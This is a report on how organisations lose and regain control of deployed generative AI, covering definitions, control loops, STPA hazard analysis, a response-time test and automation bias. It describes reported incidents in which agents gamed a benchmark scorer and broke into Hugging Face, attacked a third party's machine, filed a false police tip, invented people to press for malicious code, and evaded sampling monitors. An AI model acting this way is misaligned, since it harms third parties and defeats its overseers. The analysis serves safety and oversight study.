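# Losing and Regaining Control of Generative AI in Military, Police, Medical and Financial Use

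## What it means to lose control of a deployed AI system

The people responsible for a deployed AI system lose control of it when they can no longer prevent, interrupt or correct its consequential actions in the time available. Armed forces, police forces, hospitals and financial firms now use generative AI in ordinary work and for legitimate ends, so this can happen without an attacker or any ill will. Writers on AI safety have mostly discussed loss of control as something that a future, far more capable machine might cause. The term also applies to much smaller events, and a good deal of the disagreement over it comes from that difference in scale.

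Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a 2026 opinion piece on defence, describes a hypothetical small-scale loss of control. A military operator discovers that a logistics system's data are unreliable and suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the suspension. But the system had handed part of the work to another software agent, which runs through a separate service and goes on rerouting shipments until it is too late to cancel the changes safely. The software need not intend to defy anyone for this to happen.

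### The systems and the people around them

Generative AI models produce open-ended text, images, code or plans. Most are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. On its own, such a model only answers prompts. An agent is a generative model that engineers have connected to tools, such as a database, an email account or an ordering system, so that it can take a series of actions. Its permissions determine what it can read, change, send or spend.

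The developer is the company that trains and supplies the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as an army or a bank. The operator is the person who uses or supervises it day to day, and who often had no part in choosing it.

In decision support, the system recommends and a human formally decides, as when a doctor reads a suggested dose and signs for it. A mistake then has to pass through a person before it has any effect. This protection depends on the person really checking the recommendation, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, weakens the check. An agent with permission to act does so first, and the operator has to respond afterwards.

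### Rival definitions

Most authors who define loss of control are thinking of catastrophes. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The paper was written for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review with contributors from many countries, adds the condition that the systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

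The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, defines the risk more broadly, as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and would count a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. Usage in older industries is little help in choosing among these definitions. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path. In defence documents, it can mean that an enemy seizes a weapon, that information is stolen, or that a mishap occurs in air combat.

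Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, collected these definitions and tried to settle the matter by grading events. They began with 130 works, found 40 scenarios that at least one of four published definitions could cover, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They then placed each scenario on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. Economic cost stands in for both, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

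score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Human extinction is at the top of the scale, at $550 trillion. The lower boundary comes from a 2011 risk assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. That is about $1.4 billion after inflation, or 62 on the scale. Anything below that is a deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control lies above it and covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and total, as in extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict, and the least costly came to about $30 billion.

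Stix and colleagues applied their grades to two real incidents. In one, a coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. In the other, OpenAI's Operator agent bought goods without asking, when the user had only wanted to know the cheapest option. Both would count as loss of control on a literal reading of the European code, because the user could not reliably direct the system. Stix and colleagues grade both as deviation. They argue that the code's drafters cannot have meant to include such incidents, since the code classifies loss of control as a "systemic risk" with a significant impact on the European market. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also sets the threshold well above everyday failures, and divides catastrophic incidents by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

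A threshold in dollars makes sense for national emergency planners but suits a hospital or a police force badly. A fatal dose, a wrongful arrest or a strike on the wrong building costs far less than $1.4 billion, but the harm to the person concerned may be permanent. On a graph of severity against persistence, such harm should appear as low in severity and high in persistence. But Stix and colleagues lacked separate data and used the same cost estimate for both axes, so every scenario falls on a single diagonal and a small, irreversible harm has no place on the graph. They concede that cost is an imperfect proxy and that some deviations may be early warnings of worse. Still, almost any failure inside one institution will count as a deviation on their scale, however badly the people in charge had lost control of the system.

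### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most of this literature never defines control. By their definition, people are in control when they can set plausibly attainable goals that would not happen anyway, and achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, or controls winning the lottery, because nobody can do it reliably.

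The first of the four requirements for control is the ability to set goals and change them when circumstances change. For example, an army that finds its data unreliable must be able to replace the goal "redirect the shipments" with "hold everything".

The second is a working control loop, which the next part of this section takes in detail.

The third requirement is enough capacity to respond. Chin and colleagues, following the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, call this requisite variety, meaning that the range of responses has to match the range of disturbances. They distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice. In 2014 the Swiss air force had aircraft but flew them only in office hours, so it had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours. A defence that can deal with any one missile or complaint can also fail when a thousand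 arrive together.

The last requirement is that sub-goals align with the goals above them. If a delivery company pays a bonus for every barcode scanned at the right address, a driver may scan the codes and keep the parcels. The company has then lost control of its goals, even though the driver is in control of his.

Control is relative to a goal, so it is always held by somebody and at some level. Chin and colleagues express this as a function f(g, s), which returns "yes" when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. A person or institution can get "yes" for one goal and "no" for another, even when the second is a sub-goal of the first. For example, the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four compartments flooded, but the fifth sank it. In the logistics case, the army has lost control of the redirected shipments but may well keep control of supply as a whole.

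People can lose control without any machine gaining it. If an agent files more alerts than the staff of a hospital ward can read, the staff can no longer tell which patients need care, even though the agent has taken over nothing.

| Definition | What has to happen | The logistics case |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results | Excluded, unless the missing supplies lead to disaster |
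| International AI Safety Report (2025) | Systems run outside anyone's control, with no clear way back | Excluded: an engineer can find the separate service and cut it off |
| EU Code of Practice, read literally | Humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Included |
| Stix and colleagues | Cost and persistence pass a national threshold | Deviation |
| Chin and colleagues | Somebody can no longer reliably achieve a goal they have set | Included, for the goal of halting the redirections |

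The two inclusive readings are more useful for deployed systems, provided they come with limits on time and on what counts as loss of control. If a doctor notices a wrong recommendation and strikes it out, the system has made an error but the doctor has kept control. Eurasia Review's columnist distinguishes four levels of failure: a wrong recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention and a system that nobody can bring back under control. Loss of control, as defined at the outset, begins at the third level, when an intervention fails.

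### The control loop

A control loop is the repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The idea comes from the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, and soldiers know a version of it as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). In an institution that uses AI, the loop consists of the people, logs, screens, rules and switches around the model. Chin and colleagues describe how each part can fail, mostly with examples from outside AI.

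Sensing fails when the information is missing, too coarse, out of date or skewed. Ice crystals briefly blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the crew, with unreliable readings, lost control of the aircraft and crashed. A bus company that plans its routes from its app users' data will overlook many elderly passengers.

Decision-making can fail even when the sensing is good. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Arizona detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but its automated driving system, which was not generative, did not accurately classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. NASA managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* even though engineers had identified the risk to its seals in cold weather. People under pressure may also fail to decide at all.

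Intervention fails when the mechanism for stopping the system doesn't work, when the right action comes too late, or when it is applied in the wrong place. The operator of the logistics system made a sound decision and acted on it promptly, but the order went to the main interface while the changes were coming from somewhere else.

That failure resulted from a gap in what the operator knew. Chin and colleagues cite a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, which holds that a good regulator must contain a model of the thing it regulates. If the operator thinks the system has one service when it has two, a decision that would be correct for one service can be useless in practice.

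### Finding the broken link

Safety engineers can search a loop for such faults with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a formal method of hazard analysis. It is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an account of accidents that Nancy Leveson developed for complex industrial systems. In STAMP, safety means keeping a system within set constraints, and an accident is a failure of the controls that should have kept it there. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to AI and works through an invented example in which an intelligence agency uses an agent to monitor the chats of terrorism suspects and flag planned bombings.

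The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses and the hazards. Here the loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard that leads to it is a threat nobody has identified.
2. Draw the control structure. Human overseers watch the agent through two channels: they sample both flagged and unflagged conversations, and they compare its flags with what they learn from other sources. They can retune the agent, change the terms it looks for, or add another round of screening.
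3. List the unsafe control actions. The overseers might fail to withdraw an agent that has become inadequate. They might update one that needed no update and so introduce new errors. They might act too late, or put the agent back into service too soon.
4. Trace why each of these could happen, going through the controller, the actuator that carries out commands, the process under control and the sensor that reports back.

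Step four identifies very different causes. An overseer miscalculates the error rate from the samples. A change takes so long to approve that the plotters have already switched to new coded language. Staff have come to depend on the agent and keep using it even though they see its mistakes. Barrett and colleagues also include an agent that predicts which outputs the overseers will sample and behaves well only on those. Unlike the other scenarios, which could happen in any office, this one assumes a capable and deceptive system.

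In one scenario, the overseers cause harm by correcting the agent. The agent has found patterns that indicate a bomb plot better than the listed terms do, and begins to flag conversations by those patterns instead. The overseers notice unflagged conversations that contain a listed term, conclude that the agent is failing, and force it back to the list. The agent now follows its instructions again but is more likely to miss a bomb plot. Stopping or overriding a system can therefore be unsafe, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) requires the analyst to account for that.

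Applying the method to the logistics case reveals no fault in the operator's decision, since the operator gave the right order at the right time. The faults are in the actuator and the sensor, and a better language model would not fix either. The actuator failed because the suspension never reached the delegated agent. The sensor failed because the on-screen confirmation meant only that the interface had received the order, and the operator took it to mean that the redirections had stopped.

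Barrett and colleagues do not claim that their method finds every hazard, and they did not test it against rival methods. Their tables cover a simple loop with a human controller and a system already in operation, and leave out interactions among several agents and the layers of management above the controller. A system that delegates work to other agents needs a larger diagram, and the analyst can include only the parts that someone knows about.

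### The time test

Every link in the loop can work and control can still fail, because the loop takes too long. The test is a comparison:

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until the harm cannot be reversed

Both times are measured from when the system takes the wrong action, not from when somebody notices. Stopping time ends once the action has ceased everywhere, including in delegated processes and queued jobs, and the operator has confirmed this. The Eurasia Review column counts confirmation as a separate stage, with good reason. Without it, the operator in the logistics case would wrongly record a successful stop.

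In a hypothetical case, a convoy passes its last turning point 60 minutes after a wrong order. A clerk spots the bad data after 25 minutes, and an officer takes 10 more to decide to suspend the system. The interface acknowledges the suspension within one minute of that decision, but the delegated agent's queue keeps issuing orders for 30. The response meets the 60-minute deadline if it is measured to the acknowledgement, at 36 minutes, but misses it if measured to the last order from the queue, at 65. A suspension that also cleared the queue would have fixed this. So would a rule that held every redirection for 30 minutes before release, which would move the deadline from 60 minutes to 90.

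Deployers should use the worst credible response time. If a queue usually clears in five minutes but takes thirty on a busy night, the average will understate the delay on the night when it matters most. For some actions, no human can respond fast enough. Barrett and colleagues point out that a controller who receives feedback too fast to react to must act on prediction instead, and that people are likely to predict a fast and complex AI system poorly. The deployer then has to set limits beforehand, in a form the system cannot rewrite.

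The deadline, on the right-hand side of the comparison, needs as much care as the left-hand side, because one event can have several deadlines. A bank may have hours to reverse a mistaken payment, but the customer whose rent payment bounced has already suffered the consequences. Police can release a wrongfully arrested man the next morning, but he has still spent the night in custody. With decision support, the deadline is often the moment of approval, so detection has to happen before someone signs.

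The test also requires evidence. Eurasia Review's columnist distinguishes between a system that has exceeded its authority, an intervention that demonstrably came too late, and missing or unreliable records. The column cites an August 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that agents in a cyber evaluation took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. After noticing unusual data transfers, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, and it found no resulting real-world harm. The evaluation was run with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. The agents exceeded their authority, but the institute contained them. Where records are missing, control is unverified, and the columnist would have the organisation reduce the system's permissions until it can show that its limits hold.

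The test works less well for slow failures. Oversight can erode over months as staff grow complacent or lose the skill to do the work themselves, and Stix and colleagues warn that it may be hard to say when control was lost. For such failures, the institution has to redo the calculation at intervals, based on its current staff and habits.

### Whose loss of control?

Some critics think the term itself does harm because it makes the machine the culprit. The argument intensified in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that provides tools for machine-learning developers. According to Zee News, the developers noticed only after several days. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil told the BBC, as quoted by Zee News, "I refuse to believe that AI did this. OpenAI did this." She compared the case to a computer fault that had led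 to hundreds of cancelled flights at American Airlines, and said nobody would have accepted it if the airline had said the computer was smarter than its staff. Rumman Chowdhury, formerly director of machine-learning ethics at X, argued that talk of a big off switch lets the industry avoid addressing the fact that agents receive tools and credentials they do not need.

The phrase "lose control" can describe a failure without blaming the machine for it. In the same article, Constantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London made the company the subject of the sentence: "A company lost control during its own capability testing." Similarly, investigators who write that a pilot lost control of an aircraft do not rule out fault by the manufacturer or the airline. The STAMP tradition goes further. Barrett and colleagues report Leveson's view that an inquiry should examine how the organisation came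 to design, run or neglect an inadequate system of control, and that it goes wrong when it concentrates on the event that set off the accident.

That answers O'Neil as long as speakers say who lost control, and of what. Chin and colleagues' definition makes these details harder to leave out than definitions that describe AI as escaping oversight.

A related difficulty with the word "loss" is that it implies there was control to begin with. Chin and colleagues mention writers who hold that humanity cannot lose a control over AI that it never had. This is too sweeping as a claim about AI in general, but it can be true of a particular purchase. If the suspend command in the logistics system never covered the delegated agent, then the army had lacked that part of its control since the day it accepted the system, and the operator on shift on the night of the bad data was the first to discover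 this.

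## How generative systems depart from what operators intended

The operator in the logistics case had to step in because the system was acting on unreliable data. Stale or missing data is one of seven technical reasons a generative system can produce a result that nobody responsible wanted, even when it runs as built. The other six are invented content, gaps in the instructions, pursuit of a measurable stand-in for the real goal, tool errors that spread through a plan, drift after a model update, and interaction between agents. Deployers usually look for such faults before approval by running the system on sample cases and counting its mistakes. This works well for older kinds of AI but much less well for generative models.

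### Why open-ended output has no settled error rate

Suppose a bank has a classifier that labels card payments as fraudulent or genuine. The bank tests it on 10,000 old payments whose outcome it knows, and the classifier gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 2%. The bank can divide the 200 into missed frauds and false alarms, compare error rates by customers' age or ethnicity, and decide whether the results are acceptable. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that this evidence is largely a by-product of building the tool. Training a narrow classifier requires defining the task, labelling examples and measuring how far the classifier's answers are from the right ones.

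Suppose the bank asks a language model to summarise a customer's file for a fraud investigator. There is no single correct answer to compare the summary with, and two good summaries may not share a sentence. A summary can also mislead even when every statement in it is true, because it leaves out relevant evidence, overstates a minor point or draws a bad inference from correct facts. Relins and Birks treat this as a problem of construct validity, which means that people have to define a quality precisely before they can measure it. "Fit for use" depends on factual soundness, completeness, framing and relevance, and different users weigh these differently. Computer code has the same problem, even though it can be checked with automatic tests. Relins and Birks cite 2025 work by Rein in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

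Test results also transfer badly from one use to another. A police force can learn something from another force's study of face matching, because the task is the same. But testing how well a language model summarises witness statements gives little indication of how well the same model would sort child-protection referrals.

The paper is a preprint on British policing that argues from concepts and other people's studies. Its claim that accuracy "cannot be quantified over unbounded outputs" is right as worded, but many real uses are partly bounded. A hospital can check whether every drug and dose in a summary matches the patient's record. If a bank restricts a model to answering with one of five complaint categories, the model is a classifier again, and the bank can measure its error rate. These checks cover only what someone specified in advance. They don't measure whether the summary as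 a whole would lead its reader to the right decision.

### Invented content

A language model builds text from likely continuations, and a likely sentence may be false. When a fact is missing, the model may still produce a plausible name, date or sum of money. Researchers call this hallucination. For example, if a credit officer asks for a summary of a borrower's accounts and the file lacks last year's profit, the summary may include a made-up figure in line with earlier years. A hospital transcription tool can also add words that nobody spoke.

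An invented figure looks exactly like a real one, so a tester finds it only by checking each statement against the source. Testing can also miss the fault because it appears when information is missing, and test files tend to be more complete than the files in a working office.

### Stale or missing data

A model can also reason well from a false premise. It relies on its training, its instructions and the records the deployer has connected, and it often cannot independently check whether these are still accurate. An agent that plans medication from a list exported on Monday can give a coherent justification for a drug that the doctor stopped on Tuesday. Outdated data also led to the strike on Minab, in Iran.

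Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found a case of this in its own security testing. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was given an exercise to find a hidden piece of data and told that it had no internet access. A configuration error had in fact connected it to the open internet, as also happened in three similar cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The model came across a machine belonging to an outside organisation, treated it as part of the exercise and attacked it. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model gained administrator access and viewed one person's personal information. Only 1% of its reasoning blocks considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned the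 model afterwards, 79% of its answers described the machine as a target built for the exercise, and the rest described it as a real machine that was still part of the exercise.

Testers normally grade a model's reasoning against the facts they supplied. If those facts are wrong, the model can reason well, get a good grade and still take a harmful action.

### What the operator took for granted

People giving instructions leave out what a sensible colleague would already know. A manager who tells an agent to clear a backlog of address changes does not add that it should skip any it can't verify. The agent fills the gap with whatever its training makes likely, which may not be what the manager assumed.

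Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several such cases. In the best known, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a homicide through the Philadelphia police website during automated testing. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content but, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms.

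The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) left a similar gap in the cyber evaluation that went wrong in July. AISI acknowledges in its *Incident Report* that nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or approval. It had not been clear that models needed such an instruction after alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend.

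Testers share the operators' assumptions, so they rarely write a test for an action that nobody imagined. Better instructions help only up to a point. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a Korean developers' forum summary of the October report, gives Anthropic's view that clearer wording might have prevented some of the failures, but that vague tasks come up every day in real use.

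### Pursuit of a measurable proxy

A system can meet a target and still defeat its purpose. For example, if a hospital asks an agent to reduce the number of unanswered patient messages, the agent might close them with a stock reply, which lowers the number without helping the patients.

The July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face began with a proxy of this kind. OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a particular software vulnerability to obtain a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's makers had not intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. That search led to the attack. The agents seem to have mainly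 wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They put much of their effort into satisfying a check that they believed was part of the scorer but that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented.

A test score can't expose this fault, because the score is itself the proxy. Someone has to look at how the system obtained it.

### Tool errors in a multi-step plan

An agent chooses a tool, gives it inputs, reads the result and uses it in the next step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes three ways this goes wrong: the agent calls a tool that does not exist, gives a real tool the wrong inputs, or misreports the result. The paper cites research by Yin and colleagues which found that efforts to improve models' reasoning make these errors more common. In a bank, an agent might read a balance in yen, record it as dollars,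 transfer out a surplus that does not exist and then report that the account is in order.

Small error rates add up over a long plan. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then the chance that all n steps succeed is

P = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 20-step plan succeeds 82% of the time, a 50-step plan 61%, and a 100-step plan 37%. Real agents do not fit this formula exactly, because they sometimes notice and repair an error, and sometimes one early mistake corrupts everything after it. But when mistakes go unrepaired, testing single steps overstates how reliable the whole plan is. Testing whole plans is hard too. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the sequences of actions open to a flexible agent, and that thorough multi-step testing costs more than most deployers can afford.

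A failed step can also lead the agent to do something new. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times, when the practice copy failed to open or closed by accident, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form. The Korean summary reports that Anthropic attributes most of its October cases to this kind of persistence, in which a model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. In the January exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target, tried eight times without success to leave the exercise, and then looked for another way to complete it. Tests that give every agent a solvable task and working tools will not reveal this behavior.

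### Drift after approval

A deployer approves a system as it stands on a certain date. Later, the developer may replace the model, add a filter or change the training, and staff may start using the system for other tasks. Suppose a police force approves a model for summarising reports, and after an update the summaries become shorter and leave out doubts that witnesses expressed. The force's own software has not changed, so nothing prompts the force to test the model again.

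Behaviour can differ greatly between one model and the next. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's published test results, gives rates of destructive action in coding work of 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18–25% for Claude Mythos Preview. The rates are high because the evaluators wrote the beginning of the model's output, so they are weak evidence about normal use. The newer model did better, but test results for the older model would still have been a poor guide to its behaviour.

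Risk can also rise while permissions stay the same. AISI had allowed earlier models to use the open internet during cyber tests and had judged the risk acceptable. It concedes that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models became more capable.

Deployers cannot see some changes to the systems they use, so a hospital, for example, would not know to retest after one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that users could not see, and later apologised, calling this "the wrong tradeoff" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). None of this evidence follows one deployed system through an update, so it supports the claim that drift can cause trouble but does not show how often it does.

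### Agents that interact

Two agents that each pass their own tests can still fail when they work together. For example, a hospital's stock agent might order gloves and its budget agent cancel the order as an overspend, after which the stock agent detects a shortage and orders again. Mitchell and colleagues describe a simpler failure, in which one agent leaves out information that another needs, or the other agent fails to ask for it.

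The number of possible pairs of agents, n(n − 1) ÷ 2, grows much faster than the number of agents, n. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and 1,200 agents make 719,400. In the OpenAI incident, METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work originating with a single coordinating agent, METR found.

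AISI saw the same thing on a small scale when one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* concludes that testing agents one at a time can miss what they accomplish together.

### Test conditions and harm in the 2026 incidents

AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs, with the internet open and the cyber filters off. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 runs that went out of bounds. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no harm, but it says that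 in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

The 10 runs cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for other settings because they were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents built on the work of earlier ones. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also implied that the task could not be solved within the rules. This only partly explains the behaviour, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or to what extent the agents treated the targets as real in their reasoning.

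The OpenAI incident did more damage because the agents broke into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. According to Homeland Security Newswire, OpenAI says the agents were research systems with reduced safeguards. METR's main findings concern the agents' behavior, not the harm to Hugging Face. Its reviewers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

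Anthropic's October cases are closer to office work. According to the Korean summary, those described in detail came from tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection. Anthropic sorts the behaviour into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and getting round limits on its web-reading tool. Eurasia Review points out that several cases arose in regular agentic use. Some involved the websites of US federal, state and local agencies. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, and that officials processed none.

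Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than its earlier security incidents, but the White House called the behaviour "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". There may also be cases that have not been found. Anthropic found the January attack late because its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of them. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

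### What carries over to a hospital or a bank

None of these disclosures concerns a hospital or a bank, and the frequencies in the security tests should not be applied to either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* argues that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce such behaviour, because they reward persistence in getting round obstacles and developers run them many thousands of times. The models in Anthropic's July incidents also ran without the filters that released models have to block prohibited cyber activity in real time. But Anthropic states that these models had received their normal safety training, so a deployer can't rely on that training alone.

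The filters are also less reassuring than they first appear. They screen for things such as malware, so they would not catch a false police tip, a form sent to the wrong place, or a hospital agent ordering the wrong scan.

Agents in the OpenAI, AISI and January cases failed after facing tasks that were impossible or looked impossible, and such tasks are common in ordinary work. Hospital staff will ask an agent for an appointment this week when none are available, and bank staff will ask it to reconcile accounts that do not match. A deployer can test whether an agent stops or finds a workaround in these situations before giving it access to live records.

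The best available figure for how often this happens outside such tests comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that models circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). At that rate, a bank whose agents produced a million completions a month could have up to 100 cases in that time. Most might be trivial. But a payment order from a bank's own agent would arrive complete and with valid credentials, unlike the visa applications, which the State Department could disregard because they were incomplete.

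## Why human review fails to catch errors

A bank that fears such a payment order will usually require a person to approve it first. Engineers call this a human in the loop, meaning someone must check or approve an output before it takes effect. But if the clerk approves every order, right or wrong, the review prevents no errors.

The problem is older than generative AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that the more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the task and the less they know about what is going on. They still have to step in when the system can't handle a case, so they face the hardest cases with little preparation. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is now happening with AI agents, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper relies heavily on research into other kinds of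 automation, and the evidence is much better for some parts of the argument than for others.

### Automation bias

A reviewer with automation bias can make an error of commission, by acting on bad advice (for example, giving a wrong dose because the system suggested it), or an error of omission, by failing to act because the system raised no alarm. The experiments described here test errors of commission.

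*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers deliberately built the trust and planted the errors, so these percentages can't be applied to a working clinic.

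Doctors have failed to catch computer errors when treating patients. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that computers had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10%.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the effect with a language model in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of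 each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians then scored everyone's diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which advice.

Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of the time with flawed ones.

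These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap of 11.6 points would be about 23 points on the flawed cases alone. But the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than believing bad advice. A simulation with 223 health professionals did include a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

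Fluent, confident prose may make people more likely to defer to a language model than to a number on a screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Two experiments on national security

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. They taught them to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing shape. The participants practised on five aircraft and then classified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice that was right or wrong at random, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. They could then change their answer.

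People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence, because these people know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. Since the advice was sometimes right, the switching rate measures how much people relied on it, not how often it misled them.

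The follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured how often people were misled by wrong AI advice. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, but these percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%.

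That finding does offset the medical results, but only partly. The cadets were volunteers and answered three years after the public did. They were also already better at the task (77% correct in practice, against 52% for the public), though the researchers adjusted for this. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training made the difference but say they can't prove it. A survey using still pictures is also weak evidence of how officers treat advice from a targeting system in the field, such as the Pentagon's Maven. Both groups also failed to take correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret because people who keep their answer may distrust the AI or may just feel sure.

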